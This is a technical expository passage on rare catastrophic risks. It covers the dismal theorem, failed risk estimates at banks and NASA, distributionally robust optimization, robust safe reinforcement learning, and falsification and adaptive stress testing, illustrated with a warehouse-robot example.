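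A heavy tail is also not enough by itself to make expected utility infinite. In Nordhaus's simplified version, the probability density of very low consumption is proportional to $c^k$, and expected utility is finite if $k + 2 > \eta$. It is finite with $k = 1.5$ and $\eta = 2.5$, but not with $k = 1$ and $\eta = 3.5$. Nordhaus examined past collapses in consumption and found that their tail didn't appear heavy enough to trigger the theorem.

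Nordhaus's other main objection is that the theorem contains no policies to choose between. If an asteroid could destroy everything and nothing could stop it, the loss would be the same whatever people did, so it shouldn't affect their decisions. The warehouse company should therefore ask how much a barrier or a slower robot would reduce the danger.

Weitzman had anticipated the complaint about infinity. Putting a floor under consumption makes the answer finite, but it then depends on the floor. With $\eta = 2$, a floor at 1% of today's consumption caps the value of an extra unit of consumption at 10,000 times its value today, and a floor at 0.1% caps it at a million times. Weitzman (2009) added in his reply, *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, that Nordhaus's own climate models used the kind of utility function being criticized.

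Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that the choice of distribution matters but concluded that the theorem's conditions do not hold in many realistic cases. The objections weaken the claim that expected losses are infinite, but the analyst still needs outside knowledge of the worst possible loss, as the Bahadur–Savage result also implies.

### Banks and the space shuttle

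Banks' tail estimates failed badly in 2007 and 2008. In August 2007, an economist told the Wall Street Journal that markets had just seen a string of events that models predicted would happen only once in 10,000 years. Taleb describes a friend who bought a package of subprime loans because 30 years of history supposedly showed that the trade was safe. Taleb put the banking system's losses at more than $1 trillion by September 2008.

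That same month, Goldman Sachs's finance chief, David Viniar, told the Financial Times that the bank was seeing 25-standard-deviation moves several days in a row. Under a normal distribution, a loss that large has a daily probability of about $3 \times 10^{-138}$. Under a power law with an exponent of 3, it is only 125 times rarer than a 5-standard-deviation loss. Everyone knew that large market losses were possible, so the more likely explanation is that the models had the wrong tail or that the market had changed.

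NASA's estimates for the space shuttle failed in a different way. Challenger broke apart on the shuttle's 25th flight, in January 1986, killing seven people. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated, wrote in an appendix to its report that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew had ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management.

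The 24 earlier flights could not settle the disagreement, because 24 successes only put an upper bound of about 12% on the failure rate. Management's figure therefore needed strong evidence from elsewhere, and any plausible estimate of the chance that the reasoning behind it was wrong would have been higher than the figure itself. A run of 24 successes followed by a loss is nearly 800 times more likely if the failure rate is 1 in 100 than if it is 1 in 100,000. The programme ended in 2011 with two shuttles lost in 135 flights, or about one in 68.

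NASA has since become less optimistic. According to MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, the agency accepts a 1-in-270 chance of killing the crew on a mission, while the actual failure rate of crewed launches is closer to 1%.

### The case that somebody knew

The Challenger disaster is weak evidence for unknown unknowns, because engineers had identified the failure mode. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, but managers were reassured because those flights returned safely. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying because the cold could stiffen the seals.

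Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, an engineer at Stanford who studies risk, argued in *On "Black Swans" and "Perfect Storms"* (2012) that these labels had become excuses for waiting until an accident happened. She accepts that statistics are often insufficient for rare events, because samples are small and systems change. She proposes adding other information, such as near misses, warning signs and knowledge of how each part can fail. Before the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, for example, researchers already knew that a huge tsunami had struck the same region of Japan in 869.

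There were warnings before the financial crisis, including one from Taleb, who wrote in 2006 that the mortgage company Fannie Mae seemed to be sitting on a barrel of dynamite. People also use the term "black swan" loosely. Kolt gives the COVID-19 pandemic as an example, but notes that Taleb opposes calling it one.

The main difficulty with the argument from precursors is hindsight. After a disaster, investigators can nearly always find somebody who predicted it, but they seldom count the similar warnings that were not followed by a disaster. The shuttle evidence is stronger than most because engineers recorded the seal damage before the accident. Even so, a warning that a system is fragile does not give the probability that it will fail, and Taleb's claim about statistics can hold even if somebody saw the danger coming.

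Taleb and Paté-Cornell agree more about how to prepare for extreme events than about the term "black swan." Taleb recommends spare capacity and limits on exposure, and Paté-Cornell recommends reinforcing the system and planning a response.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Black Swan Hypothesis* that a black swan can occur in an unchanging environment if people misjudge that environment. They define a black swan as an event that has a small but positive probability, which people treat as zero, and that is much worse than people believe. Their mathematical model separates the real world, the world as a person perceives it, and the person's estimate of that perceived world.

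As experience accumulates, the estimate converges to the perceived world. Under certain conditions, however, a gap remains between the perceived world and the real one, and more data can't close it because the data pass through the same distorted perception. The distortion doesn't change the best policy in a one-step decision or a world with only two states, but it can with three states and two steps.

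Lee and colleagues illustrate the idea with the investment bank Lehman Brothers. They say it went bankrupt within 72 hours, without any precursor, when only investors' perceptions had changed. The example is doubtful because Lehman's rival Bear Stearns had collapsed six months earlier. The model fits the warehouse better, because a cost signal that records collisions as minor delays stays wrong no matter how many episodes the company runs.

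## Distributionally robust optimization as a hedge against deployment shift

The warehouse company knows that its night log may be a poor guide to the day shift, but it has no day log to use instead. It could stop looking for the one correct distribution and plan for a whole collection of them, choosing the policy with the lowest expected cost under the worst distribution in the collection. Researchers call this distributionally robust optimization, or DRO, and they call the collection the ambiguity set. If $C_\pi$ is the cost of an episode under policy $\pi$ and $\mathcal{Q}$ is the ambiguity set, the company solves

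$$\min_{\pi}\ \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}[C_\pi] ,$$

where "sup" stands for the largest value that the distributions in the set can reach or approach.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) credits Herbert Scarf with pioneering the approach in 1958. Scarf studied how much stock a seller should order when the seller knows only the mean and variance of demand. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so the set of all distributions that match them always includes some implausible ones. In the 2010s, researchers began to build the set around the observed data instead, including every distribution within a chosen distance, called the radius. A radius of zero means trusting the data completely, and a larger radius guards against larger shifts.

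Increasing the radius of the uncertainty set doesn't always help with a catastrophe that is missing from the log. It can help only if at least one distribution in the set gives the catastrophe a positive probability, and some common measures of distance rule this out at any radius.

### Which ambiguity sets can include an unseen catastrophe

CVaR is already a form of DRO. It equals the worst expected cost over all distributions that raise no probability by more than a factor of $1/\alpha$:

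$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C) = \sup\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{Q}[C] \,:\, Q(x) \le \tfrac{1}{\alpha}P(x) \text{ for every outcome } x\Big\} .$$

Here $P$ is the original distribution. The worst $Q$ multiplies the probabilities of the outcomes with the largest losses by $1/\alpha$ until the scaled probabilities add up to one, so its expected loss is the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes under $P$. Kuhn and colleagues describe the more general result that, under a technical condition, every risk measure that satisfies a standard set of axioms is a worst-case expectation over some set of distributions.

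With $\alpha = 0.001$, probabilities can rise a thousandfold. If the company knew the true distribution, the probability of a catastrophe could rise from one in a million to one in 1,000, and the catastrophe would contribute 1,000 to the expected cost, as in the earlier calculation. But the company has only its log, in which the catastrophe has probability zero, which remains zero when multiplied by a thousand.

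The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the chi-squared divergence have the same blind spot:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_x Q(x)\ln\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}, \qquad \chi^2(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_x \frac{(Q(x)-P(x))^2}{P(x)} .$$

Both divergences divide by $P(x)$, so they are infinite if $Q$ gives any probability to an outcome that has none under $P$. A KL set of radius 0.001 centered on the true distribution would let the probability of the one-in-a-million catastrophe rise to about 2.3 in 10,000. If the set is centered on the log instead, which has no such event, the probability stays at zero for any finite radius.

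Other distances allow probability to move to outcomes absent from the data. Under the total variation distance from the two-world proof, a radius of 0.0001 lets up to 0.0001 of probability move to any outcome. The Hellinger distance, $\sqrt{1-\sum_x\sqrt{P(x)Q(x)}}$, also allows this. So does the KL divergence with the two distributions swapped, because $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ divides by $Q(x)$ rather than $P(x)$.

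The Wasserstein distance also takes into account how far the probability has to move. It is the smallest total of probability times distance needed to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the company puts a distance of 100 between ordinary episodes and one in which a rack falls on a worker. With a Wasserstein radius of 0.01, the most probability that can move there is

$$\frac{0.01}{100} = 10^{-4} ,$$

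and at a cost of 1,000,000 the catastrophe then contributes 100 to the expected cost of an episode.

The table compares sets built around the clean log. The mean-and-variance set uses an assumed mean of 5 and standard deviation of 2 for ordinary costs.

| Ambiguity set | Radius | Highest probability of a catastrophe | Contribution to expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR with $\alpha = 0.001$ | – | 0 | 0 |
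| KL divergence of $Q$ from $P$ | any | 0 | 0 |
| Chi-squared | any | 0 | 0 |
| Same mean and variance as the log | – | $4 \times 10^{-12}$ | 0.000004 |
| Total variation | 0.0001 | $10^{-4}$ | 100 |
| Hellinger | 0.01 | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | 200 |
| Wasserstein | 0.01 | $10^{-4}$ | 100 |

The mean-and-variance set includes the catastrophe, but only at a negligible probability, because the variance comes from the same catastrophe-free log. A higher probability would make the variance much larger than the log's.

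Even a total variation or Wasserstein set includes only outcomes listed in the model, so increasing the radius will not add an unlisted battery fire. If the model lists the fire but assigns it zero loss, the fire can enter the set without affecting the result. The set's exact definition matters too. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* that earlier work on sample-efficient robust reinforcement learning defined total variation sets in a way that implicitly excluded any outcome with zero probability in training.

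A Wasserstein set also depends on how the company measures distance. The worst-case distribution uses the whole radius on the outcome with the highest cost per unit of distance. For a fallen rack, that ratio is $1{,}000{,}000/100 = 10{,}000$. A fire that costs 100 million at a distance of 1,000 has a ratio of 100,000, so it would replace the rack as the worst case and add 1,000 to the expected cost. If costs keep rising faster than distance, the worst-case expected cost is infinite at any positive radius. The company can't determine these distances from its log, which contains no fallen racks or fires.

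### Robust decisions over many steps

An episode consists of many steps, and the uncertainty usually concerns what happens at each one. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, start from the observation that the best policy can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, which are often inaccurate estimates. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, makes the same point and replaces each estimated transition distribution with a set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of possible ones for every state $s$ and action $a$. The best worst-case reward from step $t$ onward then satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

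$$V_t(s) = \max_{a}\ \inf_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)}\ \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p}\big[r_t(s,a,s') + V_{t+1}(s')\big] .$$

We solve it by working backward from the last step. At each state we find the worst transition distribution for every action, then choose the action whose worst case is best. *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2003) shows that with sets based on KL bounds, this takes practically no more computing than the non-robust calculation.

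The equation assumes rectangularity. If an opponent chose the transition distributions to hurt the agent, rectangularity would mean that its choice for one state and action doesn't restrict its choices for any others. Iyengar calls this a sort of independence assumption and warns that it isn't always appropriate.

Suppose the robot goes up a ramp and then around a sharp turn on every trip. A slick floor causes a loss of 10 on the ramp and none on the turn, and a sticky floor does the reverse. The whole floor is either slick or sticky, so the loss on any trip is at most 10. A rectangular set allows the floor to be slick on the ramp and sticky on the turn, which gives a worst-case loss of 20. This estimate is cautious, but it makes the robot prepare for a floor that can't exist.

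A radius that looks strict for one step can also be very loose for a whole episode, because the risk accumulates. If a total variation set lets the opponent cause a catastrophe with probability 0.0001 at each step, the probability over 100 steps is about 1%, and the expected loss is about 10,000, compared with 100 for a single step.

Researchers mostly accept these drawbacks because the alternative is hard to compute. Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* that without some form of rectangularity, even evaluating the worst case of a single policy is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Some weaker forms of rectangularity keep the problem manageable, such as letting the opponent choose jointly for all the actions in a state.

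### When a cost limit must hold in the worst case

Safe reinforcement learning adds a limit on cost, which now has to hold for every model in the set:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \inf_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}[R(\tau)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sup_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}[C(\tau)] \le d .$$

The worst model for the reward may not be the worst model for the cost. For example, weak motors would make the warehouse robot late, while weak brakes would make it dangerous. Ganguly and colleagues explain that this rules out the usual shortcut of combining reward and cost into a single score and solving the robust Bellman equation for it.

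It can also make the penalty weight $\lambda$ fail. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-state example, adapted here to the warehouse. The robot earns 1 for each step it spends working, but it must also visit an inspection station often enough. At each step it tries to reach the station with probability $x$. An attempt succeeds with a probability somewhere between 25% and 75%, and after an inspection the robot returns to work.

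The worst case for work is that 75% of attempts succeed, because the robot is then away more often. The worst case for inspections is that only 25% succeed. With each step worth half as much as the one before, the two worst-case values are

$$V_{\text{work}} = \frac{1}{0.5 + 0.1875x}, \qquad V_{\text{inspect}} = \frac{0.125x}{0.5 + 0.0625x} .$$

If the inspection value must be at least 0.1, the best choice is $x \approx 0.42$, which gives a work value of 1.73. Suppose an algorithm instead maximizes $V_{\text{work}} + \lambda V_{\text{inspect}}$. The best choice is then $x = 0$ at $\lambda = 2.4$, so the robot never tries to reach the station, and $x = 1$ at $\lambda = 2.5$, so it tries at every step. No value of $\lambda$ makes 0.42 the best choice, and an algorithm that keeps adjusting $\lambda$ may alternate between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$.

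Strong duality fails because the best value the penalty method predicts, 1.75, is higher than any policy that meets the requirement can achieve. Ma and colleagues report a much larger gap of 21/22, but they calculate it for an inspection requirement of 1, and no policy in their example can get above about 0.22. Their conclusion still holds because there is a small gap at a requirement of 0.1.

Newer algorithms avoid the penalty weight. The algorithm by Ma and colleagues reduces the constraint violation whenever it exceeds a set tolerance and otherwise improves the reward. They prove that this comes close to the best feasible policy, but with a remaining error that grows with the size of the ambiguity set. The algorithm by Ganguly and colleagues minimizes the larger of a scaled-down main objective and the worst constraint violation. It took 49 to 177 seconds on four small test problems, while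 an earlier method took 191 to 620 seconds. Both algorithms need a separate procedure that accurately finds the worst case in the ambiguity set.

### States that training never reaches

Even when an ambiguity set includes an unseen event, the agent may not know what to do after it. Lu and colleagues prove this with an example in which the agent starts in a good state and never leaves it during training. The ambiguity set is a total variation set with radius $\rho$, so in the worst case the agent falls into a bad state with probability $\rho$. One of two actions gives it a better chance of returning to the good state, but which action does so differs between two otherwise identical worlds.

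The agent never visits the bad state in training, so its experience is the same in both worlds, and whatever it plans to do in that state will be wrong in one of them. Over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, its total shortfall compared with the best robust policy is at least proportional to $\rho HK$ in one of the worlds, so the average shortfall per episode does not approach zero however many episodes it trains for. This is the two-robot argument again, except that here the agent doesn't know how to recover from a failure. The argument also applies when the bad state is possible but extremely rare in training. If the probability of reaching it is $2^{-H}$, the agent needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with $H$.

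The difficulty disappears if the agent can practise in the bad state, for instance in a simulator that can start from any state. Without such a simulator, Lu and colleagues make learning possible by assuming that the worst state has a robust value of zero, the lowest possible. A simple example is a failure state that the agent can never leave and where it receives no reward.

Under this assumption, the opponent does most damage by taking probability $\rho$ away from the best next states and moving it to the zero-value state. The remaining probability, $1-\rho$, lies on the worst of the next states that the agent has seen. If $V$ is the value of the next state and $P$ its distribution in training, the worst-case value is therefore

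$$(1-\rho)\ \inf\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{Q}[V] \,:\, Q(x) \le \frac{P(x)}{1-\rho} \text{ for every } x\Big\} .$$

The set in this formula is the CVaR set with $\alpha = 1-\rho$, applied to low rewards instead of high costs. It contains only states that occur in training, so the agent can estimate everything it needs. Lu and colleagues give an algorithm whose data requirements grow only polynomially with the size of the problem.

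The assumption works because it supplies the value of the unseen state, so the agent has nothing to learn there. That may be reasonable for a robot that shuts down after pulling over a rack. It would poorly describe an accident in which the robot could still stop, back away or call for help, because the harm would then depend on actions the agent had never practised.

### Experiments with robust safety limits

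Ma and colleagues tested their algorithm on a grid of 24 squares, where stepping off the edge or onto a blocked square had a cost of 1. The policy had to keep its expected cost below 0.2. Moves always worked in training but could slip in the test environment. The robust algorithm learned a longer, safer route to the goal, while a non-robust algorithm called CRPO learned the shortest route, which risked exceeding the limit once moves could slip.

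Slips had zero probability in training, so a CVaR or KL set of the kind described above would have excluded them. Ma and colleagues used a set based on Euclidean distance between probabilities, which could include them. But the model already contained the blocked squares and their penalties, so the agent only had to allow for landing on them by accident.

As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, tested a robust method on real machines, a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. They start from a bound on the expected cost in the real world:

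$$C_{\text{real}} \le C_{\text{sim}} + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\overline{W} .$$

Here $C_{\text{sim}}$ is the expected cost in simulation, and $\overline{W}$ is the average Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real next states. The constant $L$ limits how quickly the expected future cost can change between neighbouring states, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound multiplies $\overline{W}$ by $99L$.

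Estimating $L$ or $\overline{W}$ requires real data, so SPiDR instead runs several simulators with different physical settings and adds a penalty wherever their predictions of the next state differ. The proof of safety requires this penalty to be at least as large as the effect of the real mismatch. If every simulator leaves out oil on the floor, they may all predict the same wrong braking distance.

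In the real-world trials, SPiDR stayed within its cost limits on both machines. Domain randomization, the main alternative, trains one policy across many simulators with different settings and limits only its average cost. It met the limits in simulation but greatly exceeded them on the real machines. On the Go1, a robust method called RAMU followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell over in the rest, though As and colleagues used its default settings. SPiDR completed every trial without a fall. In six simulated tasks with a mismatch between training and testing, SPiDR again met every limit, and domain randomization met none. In one of these tasks, which involved a race car, the training simulator left out some effects present in the test. SPiDR was the only method to stay within the limit there, so its penalty can help even when the simulators omit something.

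The largest comparison, *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026), tested standard and robust algorithms under 273 perturbations, including changes to gravity, body shape, motor strength, sensor noise and delays. At the mildest of four levels, the robust algorithms scored an average of 10.3 points more than the standard ones, on a scale where 0 and 100 are reference scores for each task. At the most severe level, the lead was 5.1 points and both groups performed much worse. In the walking and running tasks, the mildest level changed gravity by 10% and the most severe by 40%. One of the leading robust methods had trained with variations of at most 10%.

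When Chen and colleagues combined several kinds of shift, even the strongest algorithms scored less than half as much as they did in normal conditions. Methods also did not reliably perform best on the kind of shift they were designed for.

Methods sometimes performed a task well while violating the safety limit. When a robot arm had to open a drawer, SPiDR succeeded in 99.6% of episodes, and a version of domain randomization succeeded about as often. But SPiDR stayed within the limit on joint strain in 84% of episodes, and domain randomization did so in none. Every test condition lay outside the training range.

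Some researchers include a deliberate opponent in their tests. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports almost no safety costs for its algorithm in simulated tasks, even with an added disturbance designed to push the agent into violations.

These experiments are good evidence that robust training can reduce common violations, but they provide very little evidence about rare ones. Each trained policy had ten trials on the real Go1, and even 50 trials without a fall would be consistent with a failure probability of up to 6% at 95% confidence. In the drawer task, the best method still broke its limit in about one episode in six. A warehouse company worried about a failure in one episode in a million would need a reason to believe that the same methods also work on failures far too rare for these tests to reveal.

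### Whether robust policies are too cautious

Kuhn and colleagues explain that DRO developed partly in response to the most common objection to robust methods, that they prepare for disasters that will never happen. Classical robust optimization guards against the worst outcome deemed possible, regardless of its probability. DRO instead guards against the worst probability distribution, which can give a terrible outcome a small probability.

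DRO can still be too pessimistic to guide a decision. If the company uses a total variation set with a radius of 0.01 for the costs of a whole episode, the worst case includes a 1% chance of catastrophe. That chance contributes 10,000 to the expected cost of every policy, even one that leaves the robot parked all day. Like Nordhaus's unstoppable asteroid, it gives the company no basis for choosing between policies.

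A Wasserstein set can do better if its distances reflect real danger. Suppose one policy keeps the robot twice as far from the racks, and the company judges that this doubles the distance to a catastrophe from 100 to 200. With a radius of 0.01, the catastrophe contributes 50 instead of 100, so the method favours the more careful policy. This helps only if keeping away from the racks makes an accident less likely, which is an assumption about the warehouse.

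Experiments suggest that modest robustness need not reduce performance much. In tests by As and colleagues, SPiDR performed about as well as domain randomization on the real Go1 and better on the race car, where it drove more slowly and avoided overshooting the target. They acknowledge that the penalty can also keep an agent away from situations that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation.

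Chen and colleagues' overall comparison looks favourable too, but part of the robust methods' lead came from the learning algorithms they were built on. The two families of robust methods that learned by interacting with a simulator scored 5.5 and 6.6 points higher than their own non-robust versions. Those that learned from a fixed dataset gained less, and one family gained nothing.

These results answer the objection for ordinary variations in weight, friction or delay, but not for very large ambiguity sets. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) notes that many practical methods give up some performance under normal conditions in exchange for conservative guarantees. Training against an opponent can avoid some of the heavy computation, but it is often unstable and may protect against only a narrow range of disturbances.

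### Choosing the radius

If the only problem is a small sample, statistical methods can set the radius of the ambiguity set. Iyengar builds the ambiguity sets from confidence regions, which contain the true probabilities with a chosen level of confidence. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* likewise derives a confidence region from an observed history and finds the policy with the best worst-case performance over that region. As data accumulate, the region shrinks and the robust solution approaches the ordinary one.

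The rule of three is a simple example. After $n$ clean episodes, it allows any catastrophe probability $q$ for which

$$-\ln(1-q) \le \frac{3}{n} .$$

The left-hand side is the smallest possible value of $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ when $P$ is the clean log and $Q$ gives the catastrophe probability $q$. The rule of three is therefore a robust bound with radius $3/n$, provided the set is defined with the version of KL divergence that allows unseen outcomes.

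With 100,000 night episodes, this radius allows a catastrophe probability of up to $3 \times 10^{-5}$, which adds 30 to the expected cost. With 10 million episodes, that contribution falls to 0.3. But the unsafe robot from the two-world proof causes a catastrophe in 1% of day episodes, at an expected cost of 10,000. The total variation distance between its clean night log and its day shift is at least 0.01, no matter how many nights it works. If the company uses the statistical radius, collecting more night data weakens its protection against the day shift.

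The company needs a radius that covers the difference between night and day, but it can't get one from the night log. *When Environments Shift* (2026) describes the same problem for vehicles whose surroundings change in traffic density, visibility or social norms. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods based on Wasserstein-type distances, treats choosing which shifts to consider plausible as the central question.

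One answer is expert judgment. An engineer may know that brakes lose at most half their force on an oily floor, or that a loaded pallet never weighs more than a tonne. Limits like these are easier to defend than an abstract radius of 0.01, because people can check them against measurements and equipment specifications. Chen and colleagues similarly measured the size of each kind of shift on a real robot that inserts a battery into a computer mouse, and marked it on the same scale as their simulated tests.

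Another way to choose the radius is to measure shifts in other environments. Suppose the company runs robots in ten warehouses and measures how far each one's day shift differs from its night shift. It could use the largest of the ten differences as its radius. If the new warehouse is effectively a random draw from the same population, the chance that its difference is larger than all ten is at most one in eleven. To reduce that chance to one in 1,000, the company would need measurements from 999 warehouses, however many episodes it had recorded in each. The measured differences would also leave out any catastrophe that had not yet happened in those warehouses.

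## Falsification and adaptive stress testing

To use a robust method, someone has to decide in advance how far deployment might depart from the log. With a simulator, engineers can instead safely try to make the robot fail. Falsification is a search for an input or sequence of disturbances that makes a system violate a stated requirement. Disturbances are the parts of the environment that the tester controls, such as sensor noise, wind or another vehicle's braking.

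*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes falsification from the related tasks of finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. A search alone can't estimate that probability, because it produces failures far more often than ordinary use would.

### Turning a safety rule into a score

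Engineers usually write the requirement in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time. In signal temporal logic, a common choice for vehicles and machines, **G** means "always", **F** means "eventually", and a subscript gives the time interval. One of Corso and colleagues' examples forbids two aircraft from being within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment:

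$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,\infty)}\ \neg\,(d_h < 500 \ \wedge\ d_v < 100) .$$

A true-or-false check of this rule can't guide a search, because a run that barely satisfies the rule and one that satisfies it easily both pass. The search therefore uses a robustness score, which is positive if a run satisfies the rule and negative if it violates it. The size of the score shows by how much. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the standard definition, which builds the score from the parts of the formula.

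| Formula | Robustness score |
|---|---|
| $h(t) \ge 0$ | $h(t)$ |
| not $\varphi$ | minus the score of $\varphi$ |
| $\varphi$ and $\psi$ | the smaller of the two scores |
| $\varphi$ or $\psi$ | the larger of the two scores |
| always $\varphi$ | the lowest score of $\varphi$ in the interval |
| eventually $\varphi$ | the highest score of $\varphi$ in the interval |

Suppose the warehouse robot follows a forklift truck 1.5 metres ahead, with both moving at 2 metres per second. The rule is that the gap $g(t)$ must stay at or above 0.2 metres for ten seconds:

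$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,10]}\,\big(g(t) \ge 0.2\big), \qquad \rho = \min_{0 \le t \le 10}\big(g(t) - 0.2\big) .$$

The forklift brakes at a constant rate $b$ until it stops. The robot starts braking half a second later, at 2 metres per second squared, and needs 2 metres in all to stop. If $b$ is at least 2, the gap is smallest once both have stopped, when it is $1.5 + 2/b - 2$ metres.

| Forklift braking $b$ (m/s²) | Smallest gap (m) | Score $\rho$ |
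|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2.5 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.17 | −0.03 |

The robot passes the first three tests, but its falling score tells the search to try harder braking. Violations begin just above 2.86.

### Searching for a negative score

Most searches vary many numbers at once. In Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' main example, a simulated car must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds, and the search chooses seven throttle settings and three brake settings. Full throttle at the first three settings and none afterwards gives a top speed of 119.6 in that time, so the score is about 0.4. Full throttle throughout gives 120.2 and a score of about −0.2.

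Simulated annealing, a common search method, changes the inputs at random and keeps the change if the score falls. If the score rises by $\Delta$, it still keeps the change with probability $e^{-\beta\Delta}$, where $\beta$ controls how selective it is. Accepting some increases helps it escape local minima when a violation exists elsewhere.

Developers of these tools compare them each year in a competition called ARCH-COMP. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem in which the tool controls only the throttle and brake of the front car in a line of five. The tool has to make some pair of neighbouring cars come within 7.5 units of each other during the first 50 seconds. Several tools could run at most 1,500 simulations per search.

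Knowing something about the system makes a search much faster. The developers of one ARCH-COMP tool, ATheNA, reverse-engineered each model and wrote extra scores to steer the search toward likely violations. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues gave a large language model the names of the signals and had it propose the inputs. Their method needed fewer simulations on average than the competing tools on 14 of 21 requirements, and on six it typically found a violation in its first simulation. A language model can suggest full throttle as a likely way to break a speed limit before any simulation is run, whereas a purely numerical optimizer has no information about the system until its first test.

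### Looking for the most likely failure

Christiano's point that a hostile enough environment can defeat any policy applies to simulators too, since an oncoming car can always swerve into a vehicle's lane at the last moment. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore look for the most likely path to a failure. They treat the tester as a reinforcement learning agent whose actions are the disturbances. At each step, it chooses a disturbance $x$ in state $s$ and receives the reward

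$$R(s,x) = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure,} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one,} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step.} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_E$ is a nonnegative bonus, and $d$ is the miss distance, such as how close two aircraft came to each other. The disturbance model $p(x \mid s)$ gives the probability of each disturbance, or its probability density for continuous disturbances. Adding log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among runs that end in failure, the agent gets the highest reward for the most likely one.

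Suppose $R_E$ is zero and one crash requires three disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each, while another requires a single one-in-a-million disturbance. If all the other steps are certain, the first crash earns −6.9 and the second −13.8, so the agent should learn to cause the first. But a run with no unusual disturbances and a miss distance of 5 would earn −5, which is better than either crash, so the penalty for missing must be large. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) sets it at 10,000 plus 1,000 times the distance between the car and the pedestrian.

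Lee and colleagues optimize the reward with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of disturbance sequences. Each iteration follows promising branches, adds a new one and completes the run with random disturbances. The algorithm then updates its estimate $Q(s,x)$ of the total reward from choosing $x$ in state $s$. Among the existing branches, it chooses the one with the highest

$$Q(s,x) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,x)}} ,$$

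where $N(s)$ and $N(s,x)$ count visits to the state and the branch. The second term favours branches that the search has rarely tried, and $c$ sets its weight.

Tree search can work even without access to the simulator's internal state. Lee and colleagues let the search choose only the seeds of the simulator's random number generator, which determine the disturbances. The search returns to an earlier state by restarting the simulator and replaying the same seeds.

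Koren and colleagues also tried deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network maps the simulator's current state to a distribution of disturbances. The network can apply what it has learned in one state to similar ones, while their tree search treats each history of seeds as a separate case.

A further version, differential adaptive stress testing, compares a new system with an old one. Two simulators run in parallel from the same seeds, and the total reward is

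$$\underbrace{R_E e_1 - d_1(1-e_1)}_{\text{new system}} \;-\; \underbrace{\big[R_E e_2 - d_2(1-e_2)\big]}_{\text{old system}} \;+\; \text{log-likelihoods of both runs},$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are 1 if the corresponding system fails and 0 otherwise. The agent earns most by making the new system fail in a situation that the old one handles safely.

### Near-collisions in the air

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It was being developed to replace an older system, TCAS. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The simulated pilots always obeyed the system, starting five seconds after the first instruction and three seconds after any later one. Otherwise, the search controlled how they flew.

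Adaptive stress testing found near-collisions from 18 of 100 starting positions with two aircraft, and from 25 of 100 with three. With the same computing time, random simulation of the two-aircraft encounters found none. The 18% is the search's success rate, and the actual risk of a near-collision is far lower. In nearly six million random encounters drawn from the same model of American airspace, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision rate of about 1.7 in 10,000.

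Some failures were useful to the developers. In one three-aircraft case, the aircraft exchanged conflicting messages in pairs, and the system gave all three the same climb rate to follow, so they drew closer without separating vertically. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it. Other failures required pilots to manoeuvre against an instruction before obeying it, or to accelerate suddenly toward another aircraft. Lee and colleagues thought such sudden manoeuvres were even rarer than their model predicted, because the simulator left out the early traffic alerts that pilots normally receive.

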